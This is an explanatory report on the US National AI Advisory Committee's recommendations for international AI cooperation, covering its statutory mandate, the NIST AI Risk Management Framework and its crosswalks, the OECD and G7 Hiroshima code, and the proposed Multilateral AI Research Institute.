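# The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's Recommendations on International AI Cooperation

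## The committee, its legal mandate and its international advice

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the President on artificial intelligence. Congress created it by statute, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints its members. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance for industry and government, administers it. Between May 2023 and January 2025, the committee produced about three dozen papers on AI policy. Most dealt with domestic matters such as jobs, government purchasing and policing. A smaller number addressed which countries the United States should work with on AI, through which bodies, and on which topics.

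The committee can only make proposals to the President and Congress, and cannot make rules or sign agreements. It is therefore important to distinguish what the committee proposes from what it only mentions.

### The members

The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed 27 people to the committee before its first meeting on 4 May 2022. Based on the affiliations in the department's announcement, twelve worked for companies (including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic) and seven for universities. The other eight came from nonprofits, a software trade association and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, became chair, and James Manyika of Google became vice chair. A year later, the committee's first report (NAIAC, 2023) listed 26 members, no longer including Zoë Baird of the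 Markle Foundation. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024) reported that four more people joined in September 2024.

Members serve unpaid three-year terms, and the Secretary may appoint them to a second. Several come from companies that sell AI services worldwide and would benefit from consistent rules across countries. This interest is relevant when weighing the committee's arguments for such rules, but it is not a reason to dismiss them.

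### Section 5104 and "strategic allies"

The committee's legal basis is section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up the National AI Initiative, a coordinated federal programme of AI research and development. Despite its title, the Act became law on 1 January 2021, as part of that year's defence authorisation act, Public Law 116-283. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, also gives January 2021. However, NAIAC wrote in the draft report of January 2025 that President Trump had signed the Act on 20 December 2019. That date is about a year too early, and Trump in fact vetoed the defence bill, which became law when Congress overrode the veto.

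Section 5104, titled *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* in the U.S. Code, lists thirteen subjects for the committee's advice. The international one, the eleventh, covers "opportunities for international cooperation with strategic allies" on AI research, the development of standards, and the compatibility of regulations.

This wording favours technical and commercial cooperation with countries that are already close to the United States. It leaves out China and other rivals, as well as poorer countries, the United Nations and every other global body, and it does not name safety as an area for cooperation. The tenth duty does cover safety, but only whether the Initiative addresses it adequately. Congress seems to have chosen the phrase "strategic allies" deliberately, because it used it again in the U.S. Code list of the Initiative's own activities, this time with the qualifier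 "as appropriate".

The wording of its mandate probably does not constrain the committee much. The thirteen duties follow the word "including", so the list is open, and the committee may advise on anything related to the Initiative. Its August 2023 memo concerns emerging economies, the committee's term for countries that are not wealthy allies, and its January 2025 draft contains proposals meant to fit with the work of a UN panel. Congress arguably asked for neither. The open list permits both, but it is a weaker mandate than the committee had for its work with allies.

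Section 5104 also required the committee to report to the President and several congressional committees within a year of 1 January 2021, and at least every three years after that. The Commerce Department was late in setting up the committee. Its members first met four months after the first deadline, and their first report came out in May 2023.

### How a recommendation comes about

Small groups of members write the first drafts. For the first report, the committee had five working groups, and each member sat on two. The full committee then had to agree on the text, which NAIAC presented as its consensus while noting that it did not necessarily reflect the complete opinion of every member. Brookings (2023) hosted several members on the day the draft of that report came out, and its moderator introduced them as experts speaking for themselves, "not for the NAIAC". The committee reorganised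 soon afterwards. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* lists nine new areas of work, including an "International Arena" group on AI policy and AI-enabled solutions.

A working group drafts each recommendation and the committee approves it. Nobody has to follow the recommendation, and section 5104 does not require the President to reply to it.

The committee also issued findings, statements and proceedings. Findings set out what members had learned about a subject. Statements take a position, for instance in support of an executive order, and proceedings record what speakers told the committee at an event. An archive list from January 2025, NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), divides the committee's papers into nineteen "Reports", each with "recommendation" in its title, and fourteen "non-decisional documents". "Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting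 Approach" appears under both headings, once as a recommendation and once as a paper by the working group on the subject.

NIST files the Year 1 report of May 2023 as non-decisional, although it contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions, five of them international. The label is a poor reason to discount those five. In a summary of its work, NAIAC (2024) called the 24 "concrete actions for the White House", and in its January 2025 draft it cited some of them as recommendations it had already published.

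The international passage of the January 2025 draft opens with a list of recent events, including the publication of the G7's principles for advanced AI, two AI summits and a UN report. The committee's own proposals follow. The list shows that the members knew of these initiatives, but it is not advice about them.

### The papers and the forums

The committee's international advice is spread across a handful of documents. These include the safety papers, because safety institutes became one of the main channels for cooperation between governments.

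| Date | Paper | NIST's heading |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Year 1 report | Non-decisional |
| August 2023 | Recommendation: International Emerging Economies | Reports |
| October 2023 | Recommendation: Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems | Reports |
| October 2023 | Statement: On AI and Existential Risk | Non-decisional |
| December 2023 | Recommendation: Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute | Reports |
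| May 2024 | Findings and Recommendations: AI Safety | Reports |
| January 2025 | NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump (draft) | Later than the archive list |

Two proposals recur from the first paper to the last. One is to get other countries to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance on finding and managing the risks of AI systems. The other is to found a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI), a research centre in the United States that allied countries would share.

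Several international bodies come up often in this field. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body of governments and experts launched in 2020, has since partnered with the OECD. The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Canada. In 2023 its members began the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI, and that October they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The Quad is a looser grouping of the United States, Australia, India and Japan. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, founded in 2021, gave American and European officials a forum for aligning their technology policies.

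Most of these fit the phrase "strategic allies" fairly well, but the United Nations and the AI summits do not. Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations. An advisory body to its Secretary-General published *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report with seven recommendations, in September 2024. China attended the first AI summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Others followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025.

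### The vote of January 2025 and what became of the committee

On 28 January 2025, eight days into Trump's second term, the committee met online and voted in favour of the draft report to the new administration. With their reader in mind, members had tied each of the draft's five general priorities to an executive order or a plan from Trump's first term. According to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025), Vogel called the recommendations "the start of a dialog with the administration's AI leadership". Links on the committee's web page, including the one to members' biographies, already redirected to the White House site.

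The draft has ten focus areas, and the international proposals make up the second half of the eighth, on AI governance. They received little attention. Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, mentioned them. The law firm Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) goes through the draft area by area for clients, but under the eighth heading it lists only the two proposals on safety and omits the one on international alignment.

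In March 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the draft, that the committee had voted on a final version. It would go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, then to the White House, and was due to be published within the month. This may have been a second vote or a late account of the January one. The same person described the committee's priorities as competitiveness, workforce, AI literacy, education "and so forth", and did not mention other countries. A final version does not appear to have been published, and the text in circulation is still the draft, marked "pre-decisional" on every page.

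There is no record that the committee has ended, but it shows little sign of activity. In April 2025 NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members* (2025) listed it among ten existing advisory committees and invited nominations. Under the notice, the committee is to have 9 to 35 members and meet at least twice a year. A later NIST bulletin, which cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, asked for nominations again. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, last updated on 22 July 2026, showed nominations still open but no meetings scheduled. The page does not include a membership list, which has to be requested from NIST in writing.

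The committee may have fallen below its minimum of nine members. The first members' three-year terms ended in the spring of 2025. If the Secretary reappointed none of them and named nobody new, only the four people who joined in September 2024 would remain. No reappointments have been publicly announced, so it is unclear whether this happened. ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, a speaker's biography, describes Vogel's time as chair in the past tense, which is weak evidence that the first members were not reappointed.

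NIST continues to seek members for NAIAC, which suggests that the committee still exists on paper, although the administration has abolished many panels like it. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, an NPR story from 2026, cites a *Nature* analysis that found more than 100 terminated science-focused committees, but the story does not name NAIAC among them. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

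Section 5104 also exempts NAIAC from section 14 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, under which an advisory committee normally ends after two years unless the government renews it. NAIAC therefore cannot lapse for lack of renewal, and only Congress can repeal section 5104. However, its seats can be left empty without any formal decision.

Meanwhile, the White House has turned to other advisers. In March 2026, Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison and Jensen Huang to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which will advise on AI policy, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). In October, Trump unveiled a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, identified its heads as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

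If NAIAC meets again, its international work may have a different focus. NIST now tells candidates that they may have to advise on topics from the AI Action Plan, including "international AI diplomacy and security". According to the House Science Committee's summary, that part of the plan calls for tighter export controls on chip technology and for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The House committee is also considering renewing the 2020 Act, which would give Congress an opportunity to rewrite section 5104.

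## Shared risk standards: the NIST framework, the OECD and the G7 Hiroshima Process

### The proposal to "internationalize" the AI RMF

The AI RMF, NIST's voluntary guidance from January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and lines of responsibility. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means deciding which risks to deal with and how.

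In its *Year 1 Report* (2023), NAIAC asked the administration to "internationalize" the NIST framework. It recommended funding NIST to work with the State Department on formal translations, workshops at "strategic multilateral institutions" and technical assistance to foreign governments, but did not suggest a sum or name any institutions or countries. Elsewhere in the report, it complained that NIST had too little funding to teach foreign companies and like-minded governments about the framework.

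In its January 2025 draft, NAIAC still wanted the framework to become a "common global language" on AI risk, but it no longer mentioned money, translations, workshops or technical assistance. It added that a UN advisory body had also called for a standardised approach.

The committee's argument in 2023 rested on four claims:

- Governments increasingly regulate AI according to risk.
- A common way of managing risk would help regulators cooperate across borders, including those of the US and the EU.
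- NIST guidance can spread abroad, as its earlier Cybersecurity Framework did.
- Companies from the US and like-minded democracies would find it easier to comply with future AI rules in other markets.

### How well the argument holds up

The EU AI Act is the best evidence that governments regulate AI by risk, but its approach is very different from NIST's. Under the Act, legislators decide which uses of AI are high-risk and companies have to accept that classification, whereas the AI RMF lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. Four NAIAC members noted in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Not all governments start from risk, and NAIAC observed that some put economic growth and sovereignty first.

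A common method would probably help regulators somewhat. If two agencies use the same terms for a system's purpose, tests and known faults, each can understand the other's findings, but they can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who is liable when something goes wrong. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) listed risk management among the topics ready for international standards, but acknowledged that organisations still need more foundational work on how to set their risk tolerances, which is the issue regulators would most need to agree on.

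There is good evidence that organizations outside the United States use NIST guidance. When NIST released version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, it said that earlier versions existed in 13 languages. In Canada, according to the legal news site Mondaq, many public bodies require their contractors to be "NIST-compliant". A large customer can write this requirement into its contracts without a treaty. But cybersecurity is an easier case than AI, because companies and regulators nearly everywhere want to keep intruders out of their networks, while countries disagree about what makes an automated decision fair.

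The claim about compliance is partly right. A company that has followed the AI RMF will have test results, named staff and records of its decisions, and regulators in most countries will want to see these. But following it gives the company no legal protection in the EU, because the AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows certain European standards, and the AI RMF is not one of them.

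### One hiring tool in three markets

Suppose an American company has software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in the United States, the EU and Japan. It has already worked through the AI RMF. To find out how much of that work it can reuse, it might consult a crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another.

One row of NIST's (2023) version of the Singapore crosswalk, for example, matches the AI RMF's item on having risk policies in place to numbered items in AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, including three on fairness. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other.

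The company can also use two crosswalks to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which are voluntary too. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares 39 topics and records "No differences noted" for 33 of them, including fairness and bias, risk tolerance, and legal and regulatory matters. The company can therefore expect its bias tests and monitoring records to be relevant in Japan. The crosswalk also lists a few additions in the Japanese guidelines, such as that companies should disclose when they retire a system. According to a footnote, however, "No differences noted" means only that the comparison found no major conceptual differences.

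The definitions in NIST's *Crosswalk 1* differ more than those 33 entries suggest. NIST links fairness to equality and equity, and notes that perceptions of it vary between cultures. Under the Japanese guidelines, businesses should try to eliminate discrimination, recognise that some bias is unavoidable, and then judge whether the remaining bias is acceptable in light of human rights and diverse cultures. Unlike NIST, which sorts bias into three categories, the Japanese guidelines do not categorise it. They also do not define privacy or explainability, although the other crosswalk lists no differences on either topic.

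If the tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, women's selection rate is 70% of men's. Under the AI RMF, the company would measure this gap, record it and decide what to do about it, but neither the framework nor its two crosswalks with Japan contain a rule on whether 70% is too low.

In the United States, the answer comes from employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination in hiring, and federal guidelines have a long-standing rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's. The company has a legal problem to investigate, even if it has followed NIST's guidance carefully.

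The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit of this kind and leaves unlawful discrimination largely to other laws, but it classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the seller must check its data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before putting the product on the market. NIST's mapping to the Act is little help with the details because it covers only the proposed version. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* dates the mapping to January 2023, more than a year before the European Parliament adopted the final text, and lists no crosswalk to the law as adopted.

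The crosswalks would save this company some duplicate paperwork and help it find further requirements, but the company could not use them to determine whether it may sell the tool.

### Risk-based and rights-based governance

Several committee members thought managing risk was the wrong starting point. In a statement appended to the *Year 1 Report*, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale wrote that they had wanted a "foundational rights-based framework" for all the committee's work. Their model was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. They considered the report's references to it insufficient and wanted Congress to pass laws, beginning with data privacy.

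Christina Montgomery of IBM wrote in her own statement that the company had advocated risk-based regulation to balance AI's potential against its near- and long-term risks. She added that companies must sometimes ask whether they should build a technology at all, so the two sides' positions were closer than their labels suggest.

Risk-based and rights-based views differ in what they allow a company to trade off. On a risk-based view, the gap in the hiring tool's shortlists is a harm to reduce, and a company might accept some of it if the tool still treats applicants better than human recruiters do. On a rights-based view, the company must first establish whether the gap violates anyone's rights. If it does, the tool's other benefits cannot justify it.

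A working group of four members presented its ideas in September 2023, and the committee issued recommendations the following month. NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023) recommends that federal agencies keep using the AI RMF but set their risk tolerance at the level that civil rights require. Each agency would define what algorithmic discrimination looks like in its own field, and regulators would need the technical staff to investigate it. If even the best available technology posed too great a risk to civil rights, an agency could decide not to use AI at all.

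This fills the gap in the AI RMF, but only with American law. The paper relies on statutes such as the Civil Rights Act, and the working group described civil rights as a core feature of national citizenship. A foreign government that adopted the AI RMF would get the method without the legal limits, and NAIAC did not propose exporting the two together. The State Department came closer to doing so with its "Risk Management Profile" on AI and human rights, which, according to NIST, shows how to apply the framework alongside international human rights agreements.

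A rights-based approach would not have removed the international disagreements either, because countries recognise different rights and interpret the same ones differently. The AI RMF is easy for other countries to adopt partly because it leaves these questions open, so a government that rejects American views on discrimination can still use it.

### What NAIAC said about the OECD

The OECD AI Principles of 2019 are short and non-binding. Under them, AI should benefit people and the planet; respect human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy; be transparent; be robust, secure and safe; and have people or organisations accountable for it. The OECD also gave governments five policy recommendations, including on research funding and international cooperation.

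The committee's *Year 1 Report* draws on the OECD in three places. It uses a definition of an AI system that NIST had adapted from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and an international standard. It praises the OECD's principles as "the foundation for international alignment" on the direction of AI development and for promoting AI that reinforces rights, and notes that six non-member countries had signed up to them alongside the OECD's members. It also recommends that the United States support existing coalitions, and names the OECD as one of four examples.

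That endorsement is not very specific. NAIAC did not ask the United States to write the principles into law, fund a particular OECD project or report on its own compliance. The international passage of the January 2025 draft does not mention the OECD.

### What NAIAC said about the G7, and how the Hiroshima code works

The G7 appears in the same list of four coalitions, and the 2023 report recommends nothing else about it. The mention almost certainly refers to the G7 in general rather than to the Hiroshima Process, which G7 leaders began only that same month.

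In the January 2025 draft, NAIAC mentioned the Hiroshima principles and code only as background. None of its five international proposals there would have the United States adopt the code, monitor companies' compliance with it or enforce it. In 2023 the committee had suggested using federal purchasing rules and conditions on federal funding to encourage American companies to adopt the AI RMF, but it suggested nothing similar for the Hiroshima code.

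The code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Developers should test for risks before and after release, including through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They should publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, share information about incidents, protect their models against theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content where technically feasible. The remaining actions cover governance policies, safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

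A company that follows the AI RMF would already be doing part of this, particularly the risk assessment and governance policies. But NIST's list of crosswalks does not include one for the Hiroshima code, so companies have to work out the overlap themselves.

The code had no reporting system until February 2025, when the OECD launched a questionnaire with seven sections that follow the code's themes. Companies that choose to take part describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes their answers online. At the launch, thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, pledged to complete the questionnaire. About 20 organisations took part in the first round that spring.

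Because the answers are published, readers can compare companies and notice when one breaks a public promise. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a company that declines to report faces no penalty. The framework is therefore useful mainly for transparency, and a company's report is weak evidence that its systems are safe.

The G7 has since given more attention to the spread of AI. At the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, its leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", which focused on adoption by governments and small businesses and on AI's demand for energy.

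### What the US government did

The government carried out parts of the AI RMF proposal, although it is hard to tell how much of this was due to NAIAC. In a summary of its work, NAIAC credited President Biden's executive order of October 2023 with putting many of its recommendations into practice, including a "strong international framework" for AI. But others were asking for the same things. Also in October 2023, members of Congress asked NIST to translate the AI RMF, according to the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Lofgren Lead Letter Urging Multilingual Translation*.

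Translations did follow. By January 2025, the website of NIST (2025) offered the framework in Japanese and Arabic. Foreign partners also helped to produce crosswalks, and NIST lists five that cover guidance from Asian governments or public bodies:

| Date | Foreign guidance | Provider on NIST's list |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Singapore: AI Verify | NIST |
| April 2024 | Japan: AI Guidelines for Business (terminology) | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
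| September 2024 | Japan: AI Guidelines for Business (concepts) | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| December 2024 | Korea: guidebook for trustworthy AI | Telecommunications Technology Association |
| May 2025 | Singapore: AI Verify and NIST's generative AI profile | Singapore's media and technology regulator |

The list of providers shows that foreign bodies were willing to do some of the work, which is a good sign for NAIAC's proposal. The last document, from NIST (2025), shows that the effort continued for at least some months under the Trump administration. However, NIST does not endorse the guidance on its list, and inclusion does not mean that either text fully covers the other.

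NIST's global engagement plan of July 2024, which Biden's executive order required, came closest to an official programme. Under the plan, NIST and the State Department would translate key documents. State, the development agency USAID and two trade agencies would use foreign assistance to train people from partner countries to take part in standards bodies. NAIAC had asked for something similar, but this help was meant more for writing international standards than for applying the AI RMF.

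NIST justified that emphasis in the plan by writing that international consensus standards tend to be more efficient, durable and widely acceptable than a collection of national frameworks with crosswalks between them. Such standards also take much longer to write, so crosswalks would remain useful in the meantime. On this view, exporting the AI RMF is a temporary measure, and its ideas will have more influence if standards bodies adopt them. NIST had already prioritized aligning the framework with standards from the International Organization for Standardization.

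Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, and his administration closed USAID in July 2025. That same month, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. The plan also lists the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 among the bodies that have proposed rules or strategies for AI. It says too many of these efforts favour burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or reflect the influence of Chinese companies. The criticism of codes may well refer to the Hiroshima code, although the plan does not name it.

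The administration wants the State and Commerce Departments to use their position in these bodies to argue for approaches that encourage innovation and reflect American values. It did not propose leaving the bodies. NAIAC also wanted American ideas to shape other countries' rules, but it hoped to do this with a method that foreign governments would see as neutral.

Revising the AI RMF for domestic political reasons could make that harder. NIST says a new version is in progress. Once it is published, the existing translations and crosswalks will be based on an outdated text, and some of the matches may no longer hold. The 39 topics in the comparison with Japan include "Environmental Impact" and "Diversity and Interdisciplinarity".

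## Joint research, diplomacy and the inclusion of emerging economies

Exporting the AI RMF was one of five international actions in the Year 1 report. In the other four, NAIAC asked the government to deepen its alliances, set up a research institute with allied countries, spend more on technology diplomacy and start a coalition on AI and the climate. Later in 2023, the committee also considered poorer countries.

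### Alliances and the "competition in values"

In its action on alliances, NAIAC recommended treaties and diplomatic agreements under which countries would jointly build and share AI systems for government use and in the public interest. It asked the administration to "consider the value of" an "Accord" or AI summits, particularly with the Global South and Asia Pacific in mind. It also recommended that US officials keep leading diplomatic meetings and "learning sessions" to promote the US approach to AI governance, and that they bring together government technology leaders from as many countries as possible.

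NAIAC worded these recommendations loosely. It did not say what an accord would commit anyone to, or which AI systems it wanted governments to share.

The committee wanted the United States to win what some have called a "competition in values", so that AI would reflect democratic values and the country would keep its competitive edge. It also wanted the United States to cooperate with a broader set of countries on shared economic and security goals, and to use AI policy and trade to "bridge differences" with them.

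The two aims are compatible when the partner is a democracy or when the shared system is hard to misuse, such as a flood forecast. They conflict over software that a government could turn against its own citizens. A tool for detecting welfare fraud, for example, links personal records that the police might also want to search. If the United States insists on democratic safeguards first, it may lose some of the countries it hopes to win over, since they can look for another supplier, but without those safeguards the agreement does little for democratic values. NAIAC wrote only that "appropriately designed software" can promote those values, and did not say which aim should come first.

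No US-led accord of this kind followed. The closest equivalent was probably a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States drafted and the Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024.

### Where the research institute came from

The Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) is the most detailed of the committee's international proposals, but the idea is older than the committee. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, proposed it in *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of its March 2021 final report. The chapter's premise is rivalry with authoritarian states, above all China, which the commission thought the United States could not counter alone. It argued that a shared institute would let allies pool talent and money and help "win the global technology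 competition".

In May 2022, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues developed the idea into a blueprint for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. NAIAC cited both works a year later. Some of the same people were involved in the three proposals. Christie Lawrence had worked on the commission's original recommendation. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford paper, was a member of NAIAC, as was Yll Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director. NAIAC's support is therefore weaker evidence for the idea than an independent endorsement would be.

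### How MAIRI would work

NAIAC wanted at least one physical centre in the United States, with researchers elsewhere taking part online. It also wanted a "federated network" of institutes, national laboratories and universities in other countries. In a federated network, each institute keeps its own management and funding but works on a common programme. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds scientific research, would lead. The State Department would handle diplomacy and the Energy Department would help with the research.

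In the Stanford blueprint, Zhang and colleagues proposed that an established American university host the institute, because building new facilities could take years. Member governments would first negotiate a founding agreement with default rules on data sharing, intellectual property and security, so that these would not have to be settled again for each project. A board of members would set broad research priorities, and an independent academic committee would choose the projects.

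The blueprint also compares three legal forms:

- NSF could fund the institute through a cooperative agreement, a flexible kind of grant in which the agency stays closely involved. The authors preferred this because it is quick to set up.
- A federally funded research centre, like the big national laboratories, would have steadier money, but it comes with heavy procurement rules, and foreign researchers might not be allowed to see its government data.
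- An endowment is easy for foreign governments to pay into, but its income can fall behind costs. The US-Israel science foundation has had no increase in its endowment since 1984.

NAIAC recommended nine allies as examples of founding members: the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy in Europe, Japan and South Korea in Asia, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also wanted the institute to collaborate with the EU. The same nine countries had appeared in the Stanford paper as existing research partners, in a list described there as "not a recommendation".

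India is not among the nine, although a few pages earlier the committee had listed a US-India AI initiative as an example of useful cooperation and called the two countries the world's largest democracies. The nine were only examples, so India could still be included. NAIAC also wanted a "mechanism" for working with emerging economies but did not describe one. The Stanford paper favored a short list because negotiations would slow down if too many countries joined. That is a fair point, but a short list also meant that the countries with the least computing power and research money would join after others had written the rules.

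### What $60 million would buy

NAIAC thought that NSF could set up MAIRI under its existing powers, but still wanted Congress to authorise the institute formally and provide at least $60 million over five years, or $12 million a year. The figure probably comes from the commission, NSCAI, whose *Funding Recommendation Table* lists $12.15 million a year for MAIRI, with $10 million for research and staff, $2 million for infrastructure and $150,000 for administration. A separate line lists another $11.3 million for a shared cloud computing service for allied researchers, which the commission saw as a component of MAIRI. NAIAC's minimum does not seem to include this.

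The Stanford paper gives the budgets of several existing institutions, which help to put the amount in proportion:

| Institution | Funding | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRI, as NAIAC proposed it | At least $60 million over five years | $12 million |
| One of NSF's National AI Research Institutes | Up to $4 million a year | $4 million |
| Banff International Research Station (mathematics) | $10–12 million over five years, from three governments | $2–2.4 million |
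| SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory | $1.73 billion over five years | About $346 million |

MAIRI would have had the budget of about three domestic AI institutes, enough for fellowships, workshops and a moderate number of joint projects, but not for training models that compete with those of the leading companies. Foreign governments were expected to contribute, each according to its means under the Stanford plan, but none had promised any money.

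### The case for and against a shared institute

The main argument for the Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) is economic. AI research needs expensive computing, a fixed cost that countries can split. It also needs varied data. A medical system trained on patient data from one country may work badly for patients in another. A standing agreement on privacy would make it easier for hospitals in several countries to contribute records.

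Zhang and colleagues also cited an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of papers from 2010 to 2019. Papers with authors in four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited, followed by those with authors in three countries and then two. The collaboration itself may explain only part of the difference, because successful researchers attract foreign partners and a paper with authors in four countries has more colleagues to cite it.

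Cost is a minor objection at this scale. Security is a harder problem, because open access could leak useful research to rivals, while strict vetting would lose some of the talent the institute was meant to attract. The Stanford proposal would have kept the work largely unclassified, required researchers to disclose their foreign ties, and run projects on approved computers. It acknowledged that allies would then be unable to use MAIRI for some questions they might want to study together.

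MAIRI could also duplicate existing efforts. GPAI and the OECD already brought together AI experts from many countries, although GPAI does not carry out AI research, as the Stanford paper pointed out. Ordinary joint grants are a closer substitute. NAIAC described one in which NSF contributed $1.8 million and Australia's national science agency $2.3 million to work on responsible AI, without creating a new institute. The best argument for MAIRI is its founding agreement, since one set of rules for ten governments could replace dozens of separate negotiations. But governments could sign such an agreement without setting up a physical institute, and NAIAC did not explain why the two had to go together.

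### Whether anyone funded it

There is no public record that Congress funded MAIRI or that NSF founded it. The closest attempt was a House bill with a different design, the *International Artificial Intelligence Research Partnership Act of 2024*. It would have authorised $20 million a year for the State Department from 2025 to 2028, more than NAIAC had asked for, to set up research partnerships focused on economic cooperation and workforce development. The American Institute of Physics' bill-tracking page, *International Artificial Intelligence Research Partnership*, lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction on 11 June 2024. A Senate AI bill that year originally had a section on supporting bilateral and multilateral AI research, but it did not become law either.

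In 2025 NSF, together with Capital One and Intel, announced $100 million for five National AI Research Institutes and a central hub. The institutes are domestic, and the White House intends them to support American leadership in AI.

In the January 2025 draft, NAIAC proposed MAIRI again, this time to ensure that AI "is built safely and responsibly worldwide". The draft no longer named founding members or a funding amount. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute behind the original blueprint, had suggested a variant of the idea in which "Global Majority" countries would do joint research with each other through a multilateral research institute or platform.

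### Diplomats and the climate

NAIAC also wanted more money for two new parts of the State Department, the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (established in April 2022) and the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (January 2023). It asked the White House to request additional funds "urgently" so that the bureau could hire and train staff, but did not give a figure. It also wanted technology officers at American missions abroad and better career rewards for diplomats who work on these subjects.

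According to NSCAI, allies regularly did not know which senior American official to contact about AI. More staff would help with that, but having two offices that cover overlapping subjects might not, and NAIAC did not suggest merging them.

In its 2025 reorganisation, the State Department placed the cyberspace bureau under its senior official for economic affairs and created a Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with the security side of cyberspace and AI. The envoy's office appears to have closed. The new structure can be defended because trade and security require different skills, but the department also laid off many staff that summer, the opposite of what NAIAC had asked for.

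NAIAC also wanted the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to lead an international climate coalition with the State Department, but it gave less detail on this proposal and named no members or budget. Climate models work well for the whole planet but poorly for single regions, and local governments need regional projections to plan. The committee hoped that "digital twins", very detailed computer simulations of the Earth, would help. It also hoped that countries would work together to reduce the electricity and water that AI consumes.

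No such coalition seems to have formed, and NAIAC left the idea out of the January 2025 draft. The Trump administration has since taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and proposed deep cuts to NOAA's research, so a revival is unlikely for now.

### The memo on emerging economies

On 18 August 2023, less than three months before the Bletchley summit, NAIAC issued its "Recommendation for Participation of Emerging Economies in a Global AI Summit". In a January 2025 summary, NAIAC said that including these economies would let countries exchange perspectives, share knowledge and solve problems together, and would create opportunities to address inequities and spread AI's benefits. The summary does not specify which countries to invite, who would pay for their delegations or what say they would have in the final text.

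The strongest evidence for the proposal came a year later, when the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations. It found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Rules written by so few governments are likely to miss problems that are common elsewhere, such as systems that work badly in local languages. But a small group can agree faster and on more, especially about risks from advanced systems that only a few countries build.

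The committee got the broad attendance it wanted, although India deserves more of the credit than Washington. More than 100 countries took part in India's February 2026 summit in New Delhi, and 88 had signed its declaration by late that month, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026). Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* puts the later total above 90, including China and the United States. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier.

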